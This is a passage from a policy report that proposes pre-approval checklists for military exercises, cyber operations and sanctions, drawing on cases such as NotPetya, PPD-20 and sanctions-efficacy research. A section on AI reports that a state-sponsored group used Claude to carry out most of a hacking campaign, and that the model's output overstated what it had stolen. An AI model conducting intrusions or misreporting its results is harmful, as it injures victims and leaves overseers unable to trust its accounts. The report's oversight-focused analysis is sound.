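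Studies disagree about whether North Korea responds to American and South Korean military exercises. The political scientist Vito D'Orazio compared the exercises with news events that a computer had coded for hostility, and found that North Korea did not systematically escalate its words or actions during or near exercises of either low or high intensity. Jordan Bernhardt and Lauren Sukin later studied the same exercises with different data and concluded that North Korea does respond to them. The answer may depend on which exercises and which responses researchers count.

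Garrett and colleagues show how hard it is to identify a cause even in a single case. They treat Russia's Kavkaz 2008 exercise as a response to Immediate Response 2008, an American exercise in Georgia with about 2,000 personnel, but they also report that Russia used Kavkaz to position troops shortly before it invaded Georgia. If Russia had already planned the invasion, a smaller American exercise might have changed nothing.

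This research gives planners no reason to treat every exercise near a rival as dangerous, but it does not show that a particular exercise is safe, especially one with a new nuclear element or one held during a crisis.

### If accidental wars are rare, does it matter?

In his essay for the MIT Center for International Studies, Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that inadvertent wars are rare and cites cases in which leaders stepped back. In 1962 Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, and Washington did not retaliate. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and that April Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel. Neither led to a full-scale war at the time. The American war with Iran in 2026 also fits his argument, since President Trump chose to start it.

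Lin-Greenberg's argument is a good reason not to describe every badly timed exercise as a possible start to a world war. But leaders may step back partly because they fear losing control. *Conflicts that leave something to chance*, a 2025 paper on nuclear escalation, describes the view that the threat of unintended escalation has kept nuclear powers from fighting large wars with each other. If that view is right, accidental war will stay rare only if people keep worrying about it. Lin-Greenberg himself says leaders must consider how, when and where to apply pressure, and must keep some line of communication open.

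People also die in crises that never become wars. In April 1983 American naval aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island during a large exercise in the North Pacific, and Moscow reportedly punished air-defence officers for failing to respond. Some historians make the plausible but unproven argument that this made Soviet air defences quicker to shoot that September, when the fighter destroyed the Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board.

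Caution also has drawbacks. Garrett and colleagues note that the United States sent only about 200 personnel to Steadfast Jazz, which made some allies doubt the US commitment. Shrinking every exercise that a rival complains about would also encourage the rival to complain more.

### Seven questions for planners

The seven questions below draw on the American brief, the international rules and the cases above, but nobody has tested them as a set. The main difference from the American form is that each question has an answer that should change the plan. Planners should ask them before they choose the location and forces, and again shortly before the cancellation date.

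Someone other than the planners should answer the questions about how a rival will perceive the exercise. CNAS suggests that red teams in training should treat a unit's actions as hostile and escalate in response. A specialist on the rival's forces could do the same with a draft exercise plan.

| Question | Answer that should change the plan | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| What is new since the last exercise? | A new procedure, force or location that a specialist thinks could look like preparation for war | Remove it, or tell the rival about it in advance |
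| Does any part resemble an attack on the rival's leaders or nuclear forces? | Yes, and the training does not depend on it | Alter the scenario, or practise that part at home |
| Could these forces attack from where they will be training? | Yes, with too little warning for the rival to tell the difference | Move the exercise, or divide the forces |
| What else will be happening nearby? | A crisis, a recent shooting or a major weapons deployment | Postpone, unless senior civilians want to send a signal |
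| What will the rival see, and what will it have been told? | It will see a build-up without an explanation | Announce the exercise and invite observers, even below the Vienna thresholds |
| Who will notice an unusual reaction, and whom can they call? | Nobody is watching for one, or nobody has tested the line | Postpone until both are in place |
| Have relations worsened since the government approved the plan? | Yes | Seek approval again, with a smaller or more distant version as an option |

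## What should be asked before a cyber operation?

Planners can announce a military exercise to reassure a rival, but most cyber operations fail if the target learns of them and repairs its defences. Officials must therefore judge in private, before approving an operation, how far its effects could spread and what the target would think if it found the intrusion. American presidents have changed the approval rules several times since 2012, and the published versions differ in which risks they refer to a senior official. Research suggests that cyber operations rarely lead to escalation, but there is less evidence about operations that involve nuclear forces.

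### Why approval is hard

The nuclear policy scholar James Acton (2020) argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that the risk of unintended damage is much harder to estimate for a cyber operation than for an air strike. An air force planner can estimate how likely a bomb is to miss its target and hit the house next door. Cyber planners need to know how the target network connects to others, and their intelligence may be incomplete. They usually cannot test the software on the real target first, because the adversary could discover it and fix the flaw it relies on.

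The victim also has trouble telling spying from preparation for an attack, since both begin with someone entering a network without permission. Working out what the intruder's software does may take longer than leaders have in a crisis. Even if the software only copies data, the intruder might later use the same access to do damage.

States prepare for war in this way. Katherine Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told Congress that China had placed disruptive tools inside American infrastructure. The *2021 US Code* (Justia, 2021) lists "preparation of the environment" among the purposes of military cyber operations short of hostilities.

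Acton is most concerned about what he calls entanglement, the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces. Some American communication and early-warning systems serve both. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. An operation meant to weaken conventional forces could therefore reach a nuclear system, directly or because its software spread further than planned.

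The danger of a cyber operation depends on which country it targets. China or Russia might think a US operation was an attempt to disable their nuclear forces, and feel pressure to use those forces before losing them. The United States is less afraid of being disarmed, but if it believed that Russia was hacking its early-warning system, it might conclude that Russia was trying to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear attack.

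The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered someone had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers, some of them American. A government can also suspect an attack when nobody has hacked anything, for example when an old nuclear communications system breaks down during a crisis. The other side's planners cannot prevent that mistake with a checklist.

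### NotPetya: an attack that spread around the world

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence used an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-accounting program, to deliver destructive software later called NotPetya. It spread by itself between computers and made their data unusable. Many foreign companies used M.E.Doc in their Ukrainian offices, and NotPetya spread abroad through their internal networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. NotPetya even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. A White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion.

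The planners should have asked who else used the tax software and what those users' computers were connected to. The answers would have exposed the risk, and finding them would not have required secret intelligence, because companies doing business in Ukraine obviously needed tax software. The planners should also have asked what would stop the damage if the malware spread beyond its intended targets.

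Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows why the second question matters. It reached about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. Most suffered little harm because Stuxnet's designers built it to damage only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, whereas NotPetya had no comparable limit.

These questions might not have changed Moscow's decision. Its planners may have foreseen the spread and accepted it, or even wanted to frighten foreign companies out of Ukraine. Russia denies responsibility.

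### How American approval rules have changed

The fullest public set of questions is in Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*. President Barack Obama signed it in October 2012, and the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. The directive required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation, including spying, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, and serious harm to U.S. foreign policy or the U.S. economy.

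The directive also gave officials six headings to consider when they discussed operations meant to disrupt or damage foreign systems. In question form, they are roughly:

- **Impact:** What would the operation achieve that better network defence or another approach would not?
- **Risks:** Could it cost the United States intelligence, provoke retaliation, make the internet less stable or set an unwelcome precedent?
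- **Methods:** How intrusive, timely and effective are they?
- **Geography and identity:** Where will the effects appear, and whose networks will they reach?
- **Transparency:** Does anyone need to consent or be told?
- **Authorities and civil liberties:** What legal authority is there, and could the operation affect Americans?

The fourth heading covers the risk that NotPetya's planners ignored or accepted. The directive warned that even a subtle operation might have effects far from its target, and it generally required consent from countries where officials expected effects. Consent might not be needed for military operations approved by the president, for self-defence, or when the president granted a special exception.

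A weakness of the approval rule was that the head of the department that wanted to run the operation decided whether significant consequences were likely, and therefore whether the president had to approve it. Acton warns that people who plan cyber operations generally have no training in judging how threatening an adversary would find those operations, so he wants specialists in foreign decision-making to take part in the assessment. None of the six headings mentions nuclear forces, so a department could address them all without saying whether the target served a nuclear system.

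Critics complained that consulting other departments was too cumbersome. President Donald Trump rescinded the directive in August 2018, according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had become a full combatant command that May, and Borghard and Lonergan, then researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, linked the looser rules to that promotion.

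The replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), is classified, so the public cannot compare its questions with those of 2012. MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* reported that it gives the defense secretary defined powers to approve time-sensitive operations. Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum, and one lawmaker who then read it expressed more confidence that it contained the necessary checks.

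The argument over speed continued under President Joe Biden. When his administration moved to give the State Department more say, Representative Mike Gallagher objected. He defended NSPM-13 as a source of speed and agility (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher*, 2022) and thought that involving other departments during an operation could endanger national security (SC Media, *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized*). At her confirmation hearing in Trump's second term, Sutton promised to reassess the rules again (The Record, *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to 'revaluate' offensive cyber guardrails*).

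Gallagher had a point about the workload. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 percent more than the year before, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That is about 22 a day, and although many were presumably defensive, no president could examine them all. Some delegation is unavoidable, so it is important to answer the first question correctly, because the answer determines whether an operation is treated as routine or goes to a senior official.

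The newest published rules are for a programme Trump created in August 2026 that lets vetted private companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups for the government. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), one official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security review every proposal, and both must approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or one that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. A company must stop if it finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States.

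The 2026 programme's requirement of written approval for every operation is strict, and its duty to stop is a useful addition. But its definition of a forbidden outcome is narrower than PPD-20's test for presidential approval. In 2012, PPD-20 required the president to approve operations involving probable retaliation, major property damage or serious diplomatic harm, and the 2026 definition includes none of these. The programme does require consultation with the State Department and the intelligence agencies, and its classified annex may contain further limits.

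The memorandum also tells officials to assume that a criminal group does not belong to a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026) points out that the definition can include criminal groups that receive state support. A lack of evidence therefore lets an operation go ahead, although a government that secretly protects the group may treat the operation as an attack on itself. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the programme succeeds.

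### A public checklist for software flaws

Many cyber operations depend on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. A government that finds one can tell the maker, who can repair it for everyone, or keep it secret for spying and attack. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In November 2017 it published the process's charter, which includes the questions officials must consider. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the release came amid concern about stolen American hacking tools that others had used in large attacks. One of those attacks, NotPetya, spread partly through a tool stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency.

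A White House explanation sorted the interests at stake into four groups. The charter lists questions for each group, and the main ones are shortened below.

| Interest | What officials must consider |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product? Will others find the flaw? How much harm could they do? Would enough users install a repair? |
| Intelligence, policing and operations | How useful is the flaw against important targets? Is there another way to get the same result? Would disclosure reveal secret sources or methods? |
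| Commercial | How would relations with industry suffer if companies learned that the government had known? |
| International | How would relations with other countries suffer? |

No single answer decides whether to keep a flaw secret. Representatives of several departments try to agree, vote if they cannot, and may appeal. If they keep the flaw secret, they must normally review it within a year.

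There is some evidence that this second look changes decisions. According to an official report released in 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which had already been through the process in earlier years. The government had presumably decided at first to keep those ten secret. The report did not give the number of flaws still kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the share the government discloses. The charter also allows exceptions, for instance when an agency has promised a business partner not to reveal a flaw.

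A yearly review would also make sense for hidden access to foreign networks. An official might approve an intrusion when relations are calm, and the target might find it three years later during a crisis.

### Britain's principles and the legal tests

*Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) commits Britain's National Cyber Force, which the armed forces and intelligence agencies run together, to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. An official could turn these principles into questions about who oversees an operation, whether it could reach anything beyond the intended target, and whether anyone has assessed its effects. But the document doesn't specify which answers would stop an operation, so it works better as a public standard than as a checklist.

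Before a cyber operation in peacetime, lawyers ask whether its scale and effects would make it a use of force, which the United Nations Charter prohibits except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. In an armed conflict, they ask whether the operation would be an "attack". The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by international legal experts, defines a cyberattack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects.

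Two further tests then apply. Distinction requires the attacker to aim only at military objectives. Proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If an army wants to shut down a power station that serves both an air base and a hospital, its planners have to weigh the expected harm to patients who depend on the electricity against the military advantage of grounding the aircraft.

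Governments disagree about whether deleting data or disabling a computer counts as damage. On the narrowest view, much of the harm from NotPetya, such as lost files and delayed cargo, would fall outside the definition of an attack. Planners who take that view could get legal clearance for a similar operation without anyone weighing those harms. The legal tests also do little to address entanglement. Spying on a rival's nuclear command network damages nothing and may pass every test, yet it could be among the most dangerous operations a government can approve.

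### Do cyber operations lead to escalation?

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations rarely lead to escalation. Gaining good access to a target takes a long time, so a government often has no suitable cyber response ready when it wants to retaliate. The effects of cyber operations are usually limited and uncertain. Secrecy also lets leaders on both sides ignore an operation without looking weak.

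Several cases fit this view. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an air strike, and the United States carried out a cyber operation against Iran instead. Western governments answered NotPetya with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges, but took no military action. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared cyberattacks with fighting in eastern Ukraine after 2014 and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the violence.

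One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

Experiments support this. When Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to members of the American public, people were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. Schneider also studied wargames held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016. Players tended to hold back their own cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun because they feared escalation, but they did not escalate when the other side used cyberattacks on them.

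The most relevant test of Acton's argument is a wargame experiment with 580 players that Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published in 2023. Teams managed a fictional crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Some had a secret cyber tool that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, some were in both situations, and some were in neither.

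Players who knew of their own vulnerability did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, which counts against the most frightening version of Acton's argument. But some gave lower-level commanders or automated systems more power to launch, a danger Acton also described. The larger problem was that teams with the cyber tool were overconfident, which encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. This fits Jeffrey Friedman's finding that security officials are generally too sure of their judgments. Before approving a cyber operation, officials should therefore ask what commanders intend to do if they believe the tool will work.

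Players in a game risk nothing, so they may be calmer or more reckless than real leaders. The historical record may also be skewed, because American operations before 2018 went through the PPD-20 process and presidents may have refused the riskiest ones. If so, the record shows only that operations which passed a careful review seldom caused escalation, and looser approval could produce worse results. Nuclear powers have also never fought a major war against each other with modern cyber weapons, which is the situation that worries Acton most.

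### What AI changes

Sutton told Congress in April 2026 that AI increases the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber operations, and that the Pentagon intends to automate some work in lower-risk areas. Someone must first decide which areas are low-risk. Acton considers this kind of sorting one of the main difficulties in any approval process. With automation, a sorting mistake would affect many actions at once.

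People may make only a few of the decisions in a cyber operation that uses AI. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. The AI's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, or supposed secrets that were already public.

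If a government ran an operation this way, each approval would cover a long series of actions that no official had seen. Officials also could not rely on the AI's own account of which systems it had entered. A rule like the one in the 2026 memorandum, which requires a company to stop when it discovers that it has exceeded its limits, works only if someone notices in time. Officials would need technical limits set in advance, such as a fixed list of permitted networks and a time when access ends, and separate records of what the software did.

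AI could also improve approval by helping planners map how a target connects to other networks, information they often lack. But faster planning would produce more proposals, and reviewers who already deal with thousands of missions a year would have less time for each.

### Eight questions before approval

Legal clearance should come first. The questions below cover risks that legal clearance can miss, and someone outside the planning team should check the answers. These questions, like those for exercises, still need testing.

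1. **Who uses the target system, and what is it connected to?** Stop if nobody knows. Narrow the operation if hospitals, other civilian services or third countries depend on the system.
2. **If the software spreads, what will it damage, and what will end the damage?** Stop if it could go on harming computers that nobody chose as targets.
3. **Does the system help to control nuclear forces or warn of an attack on them?** If the answer is yes or unknown, only the head of government should decide. Acton recommends that planners also offer an option that leaves such systems alone.
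4. **What would the target think if it found the intrusion tonight?** Postpone or narrow the operation if a specialist on that government expects it to see preparation for an attack.
5. **Who is the target, and could a government be protecting it?** If the evidence is weak, limit the operation to gathering more, and consult the foreign ministry before disrupting anything.
6. **How likely is the operation to work, and what will commanders do if they think it has?** Stop if a larger attack depends on software that nobody has been able to test.
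7. **Does it rely on a flaw that also endangers people at home?** If many of them use the product and others are likely to find the flaw, tell the maker and choose another method.
8. **What can the software do without asking a person, and when does its permission end?** Stop if nobody has tested the means of shutting it down. Set an end date, and require a new approval if relations with the target's government get worse.

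## What should policymakers ask before imposing sanctions?

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that serve foreign policy. Governments announce most of them and want the target to feel their effects, whereas cyber operations usually depend on secrecy. A government can ban exports, bar banks from using its currency, or freeze property so that the owner keeps title but cannot sell or move it. In 2021 the US Treasury published a sensible list of questions to ask before imposing sanctions, but there is little sign that it has ever prevented one. Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from under 5 percent to about 40 percent.

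### Coerce, constrain or signal

Governments use sanctions to coerce a target into changing its policy, to constrain it by denying it money or equipment, or to signal to allies, voters and other governments that they take an issue seriously. They often announce one aim while caring more about another. When the United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union in 1980, the public thought the aim was to get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan. The troops stayed until 1989. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Economic Sanctions* (1992) that President Jimmy Carter apparently saw showing resolve and deterring a Soviet move into Iran as more realistic goals. The Soviet Union did not invade Iran, but nobody knows whether the sanctions helped prevent it.

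Sanctions meant to coerce need a demand the target could meet and a believable promise of relief. If sanctions are meant to constrain the target, relief matters less, and officials mainly need to know whether the target can buy the same goods elsewhere. If they are meant to send a signal, officials need to know who is watching and whether a cheaper gesture would send the same signal.

A sanction can have two aims and achieve only one. In February 2022, according to The Japan Times (2023), President Joe Biden's advisers planned to freeze some $300 billion of Russian central bank assets. They hoped the shock would halt the invasion of Ukraine, or at least severely hamper it. The war went on, so the freeze failed to coerce Russia, but it may still have made the war harder to fund. The advisers had also kept the plan secret from Russian intelligence, so the prospect of this particular freeze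 could not deter the invasion. That was a real drawback if CNAS (2019) is right that sanctions are often better at deterring an act than at reversing it.

### The Treasury's five questions

By 2021 the Treasury was running 37 sanctions programmes and had made more than 12,000 designations, its term for adding a person, company or ship to a sanctions list. In *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (U.S. Treasury, 2021), it promised to apply a "structured policy framework" before recommending new measures. Officials would ask whether a proposed sanction:

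1. supports a clear objective within a wider government strategy;
2. is the right tool, according to economic analysis, technical expertise and intelligence;
3. takes account of the likely economic and political effects on the target, the US economy, allies and others, and limits the unintended ones;
4. comes with a plan for working with allies, banks, industry and charities;
5. will be easy to understand, enforce and, where possible, reverse.

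The last item is the most useful for coercion, because the Treasury says targets should know what would lead Washington to tighten or lift the measures. But the list has no item on whether the target might respond with force, although an official could raise this under political effects. It also doesn't give anyone the power to block sanctions. The Treasury promised only to use it for its own recommendations, while the State Department and the National Security Council lead on strategy and Congress writes some sanctions into law.

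Critics attacked the review from opposite sides. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said it lacked specific goals that outsiders could check. The Dispatch's *Will the Biden Administration Be Soft on Sanctions?* warned that Washington would limit its own freedom to act. An earlier draft may have been stronger. In *The Washington Post's Big Take on Economic Sanctions*, Drezner quotes the newspaper's account of an internal draft of roughly 40 pages, from which senior officials removed a plan for a central sanctions coordinator. The published review was about eight pages long.

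### Did the Treasury use them?

In April 2024, Under Secretary Brian Nelson told sanctions lawyers that his Treasury staff had been working tirelessly to put the review into practice (Nelson 2024, *Remarks by Under Secretary Brian Nelson at ACI's Annual Flagship Conference*). He cited joint action against Russia by more than 30 allies and partners, and new exceptions for humanitarian aid. The exceptions are better evidence that the review had an effect, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine would probably have united the allies without any framework. Nelson did not mention a proposed sanction that the five questions had stopped.

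GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) found less progress on the question about objectives. Auditors asked the Treasury, State and Commerce departments what the measures against Russia were meant to achieve, and no department had a document linking its objectives to measurable outcomes with targets. The auditors had to work out three aims, partly from nearly 300 press releases: damaging Russia's economy, hindering its war effort and holding its supporters to account.

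The 2021 review had also said the Treasury should develop an "analytical construct" to assess its programmes systematically. The Treasury set up a division for economic analysis in April 2023, but a senior official told the auditors it still had no such construct. GAO suggested simple targets, such as a percentage fall in Russia's oil revenues. State objected to "narrow, fixed" measures, and Commerce warned that rigid ones could make it harder to adapt. Commerce's concern was reasonable, since it had begun with electronics and widened its controls when other goods turned up on the battlefield. But officials can revise a target when circumstances change, and without one they can describe almost any result as progress. GAO's website still lists all seven recommendations as open.

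The Treasury did not use sanctions more sparingly after the review. It added 3,135 people and organisations to its main list in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023 (CNAS, 2025). Some later targets fit the framework poorly. OPB's *How Trump's Treasury is shifting sanctions to punish his critics* (2026) reports that the United States had sanctioned 11 staff of the International Criminal Court by December 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Nearly all of Washington's NATO allies belong to the court, so Washington had little chance of coordinating these sanctions with them.

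President Trump's second administration began its own sanctions reform in 2026. *Sanctions 2026* (Paulsen, Maloney and Thibideau, 2026) describes the reform as aimed at sanctions that have not delivered "measurable outcomes", which is hard to judge when agencies have set no targets. So far the administration has mostly cleaned up its sanctions lists. In May the Treasury removed 76 entries, including dead people and scrapped ships (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*). In July it removed 84 more from lists of over 17,000 names (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list*). The two rounds together removed about 1 percent of the names.

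On a single day in August 2026, the Treasury lifted sanctions on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the former rebel group that came to power in Syria, and imposed new ones on two of its former affiliates for supporting al-Qaeda, according to Arnold & Porter's *A Tale of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026). The two actions differed in how clearly the target could see a way to get sanctions lifted. Other armed groups could infer that breaking with al-Qaeda might earn relief.

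The Treasury also began a campaign against Iran that day. Its stated aim, reported in The Korea Times' *US Treasury chief vows to cut every 'economic lifeline' of Iran* (2026), was to damage Iran's economy, with no mention of what Iran could do to end the campaign. In December the Treasury announced in *100 Days of Operation Economic Outcast* that the dominoes were falling for the Iranian regime. Iran's leaders could easily conclude that Washington wants to overthrow them, in which case concessions would gain them nothing.

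### Legal tests in Britain and expiry dates in the European Union

Britain has written some of these questions into law. Under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, ministers may impose sanctions to meet an international obligation or for a purpose the act lists, such as preventing terrorism or deterring gross human rights abuses. The act as first passed also required ministers to have good reasons for pursuing that purpose, to consider sanctions a reasonable way of doing so, and to explain both judgments to Parliament. Before freezing a named person's assets, a minister had to have reasonable grounds to suspect that the person was involved in the activity the sanctions targeted, and had to consider the freeze appropriate, given its purpose and its likely effects on that person.

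Legal tests can work as go/no-go checks, because a court can overturn a sanction that fails them. But the UK Parliament loosened its tests within three weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It dropped the requirement that sanctions on a named person be appropriate, and let ministers copy an ally's sanctions for 56 days, renewable once, before they had to establish their own grounds. The courts have also given ministers wide discretion. In July 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by four votes to one, a freeze on the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a business associate of the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich. The law is therefore a better check on whether officials have the right person than on whether the sanctions will work.

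The European Union's sanctions guidelines, first adopted in 2003, call for targeted and proportionate measures with clear objectives, humanitarian exemptions and an expiry or review date. The guidelines are not binding, but expiry dates have a real effect because all 27 member governments must agree to any renewal. The broad economic sanctions on Russia, for example, expire every six months unless renewed. Every year, US presidents must also renew the national emergencies that support most American sanctions, but this has become a formality. For more than 45 years, they have renewed the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979.

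An expiry date makes the promise of relief more believable, which helps with coercion. But if renewal must be unanimous, the target needs to win over only one government to end the sanctions. In December 2025 the EU used an emergency economic power to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen without the six-monthly vote, so that no single member could release them.

### How often do sanctions work?

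Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known dataset of sanctions cases. The 1990 edition covered 115 cases since the First World War and counted 40 as successes, just over a third. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on both how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and how much sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A partly achieved goal to which sanctions contributed substantially therefore counts as a success (3 × 3 = 9), but a fully achieved goal to which they contributed only a little does not (4 × 2 = 8).

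In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted five, which would cut the success rate to about 4 percent. Of the other 35, he judged that three were impossible to determine, six were trade disputes rather than economic sanctions, eight had ended without the target making the concession, and 18 had been settled by force. One of those 18 was Nigeria's blockade of the breakaway state of Biafra, which began in 1967. Nigeria defeated Biafra's army in 1970. Hufbauer and his colleagues thought the blockade had contributed to that result, while Pape attributed it to military force.

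Much of the dispute arises because Pape and Elliott ask different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, and he strongly warned against expecting them to. Elliott replied that governments usually combine sanctions with other pressure, so it makes sense to ask whether the sanctions helped. A planner who already intends to use several tools can reasonably prefer her standard, but applying it requires historians to judge how much each tool contributed.

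Success also depends on the size of the demand. The 2007 edition, with 204 observations, again put the overall success rate at about a third. Sanctions that sought a modest policy change succeeded about half the time, and those meant to disrupt a military adventure succeeded about a fifth of the time. Officials who estimate the odds from past sanctions should choose cases with a similar demand, because the average for all sanctions would overstate the chance of stopping an invasion.

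Both sides of that debate mostly studied sanctions that governments had imposed, so they missed many threats that worked. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets with sanctions. Forty give in at once, and 15 of the other 60 give in after sanctions begin. The success rate is 25 percent for imposed sanctions and 55 percent for threats and sanctions together. A later dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, therefore includes threats and covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. It also contains many trade disputes between friendly countries, where demands are smaller and easier to grant, so its results are less useful for understanding confrontations between rivals.

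The sanctions scholar Dursun Peksen, quoted by ASIS International, says researchers have settled on the finding that sanctions produce some meaningful change in behaviour about 40 percent of the time. That is an easier standard to meet than Pape's. The Center on Law and Security (2016) also counts shifts in political leverage and messages that rally other countries as successes, which makes it hard for any sanction to count as a failure.

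GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2019) reviewed statistical studies and found that sanctions changed behaviour more often when governments imposed them through an international organisation, or when the target already depended on the United States for trade or military ties. These are correlations, and governments may find it easier to get United Nations backing against weak or isolated targets, which would be more likely to give in anyway.

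Even economic damage is hard to attribute to sanctions. GAO estimated how Russia's economy would have grown without the events of 2022 by using a weighted average of Poland, Mexico, Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan, chosen to match Russia's economy from 2017 to 2021. Russia's actual real growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points below the estimate, but GAO found no statistically significant difference in 2023 or 2024. GAO could not separate the effect of sanctions from that of the war, and military spending may have raised Russia's later growth figures.

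### Civilian harm and cautious banks

The largest published estimate of deaths comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health* by Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot. They used data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and linked unilateral sanctions to about 564,000 deaths a year (95 percent confidence interval roughly 368,000 to 761,000). Weisbrot helps run the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank whose *Sanctions FAQ* (2024) refers readers to its case against economic sanctions.

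They tried to separate the effect of sanctions from that of the wars, coups and bad government that often lead to them, but may not have succeeded completely. They found no significant effect on deaths from UN sanctions. Yet a 2015 study by Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier found that UN sanctions slowed growth by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points a year, much more than American ones did. Humanitarian exemptions in UN programmes might have prevented deaths, or the death estimates might partly reflect which countries Washington chooses to sanction. Policymakers can more safely conclude that broad sanctions can kill many people than rely on a particular total.

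Estimates of deaths from sanctions can be unreliable, as they were in Iraq in the 1990s. A 1999 survey implied that half a million more young children had died than if earlier trends had continued, and critics of the UN embargo widely blamed sanctions. Surveys after the 2003 invasion found no such surge. In 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the earlier figures. Iraqis still suffered severe shortages. A government under sanctions has a motive to exaggerate the deaths, and the governments imposing sanctions have a motive to play them down.

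Some of the harm comes from over-compliance, when banks refuse payments the law allows. A bank may earn only a few dollars from a charity's transfer to Syria or Sudan, but the penalty could be enormous if the payment turned out to break the rules. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for handling forbidden transactions, mainly for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. In a 2017 survey by Sue Eckert and colleagues, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Rules against money laundering and terrorist financing contributed too, so the survey does not isolate the effect of sanctions.

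Delays make the problem worse. The US Treasury took weeks to issue general licences for aid after the Taliban, already under US sanctions, captured Kabul in August 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions*. A general licence permits a whole class of transactions without separate applications. In December 2022 the UN Security Council added a humanitarian exception to its asset freezes, and the United States issued matching licences. But even with a licence, a bank may refuse to make a payment if it decides the fee is not worth the risk.

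### The 1941 freeze that became an oil embargo

Officials can also apply sanctions more strictly than their leaders planned. In July 1941, after Japan occupied southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, Japan's main supplier of oil. Friar Musings' *The Financial Freeze* (2026), a history blog, explains that Japanese buyers then needed both an export licence and a committee of officials' permission to pay with the frozen dollars.

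Roosevelt knew that cutting off oil was dangerous. In 1940 he signed a note, quoted by the Mises Institute, that called such a step "an encouragement to the spread of war in the Far East". Others in Washington were less worried. A State Department memorandum published by the Office of the Historian argued that Germany's attack on the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an embargo by promptly seizing the oil-rich Dutch East Indies. Dean Acheson, the assistant secretary of state who dominated the committee, thought no rational Japanese leader would attack the United States, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*. These officials considered how Japan would react but were too confident in their predictions.

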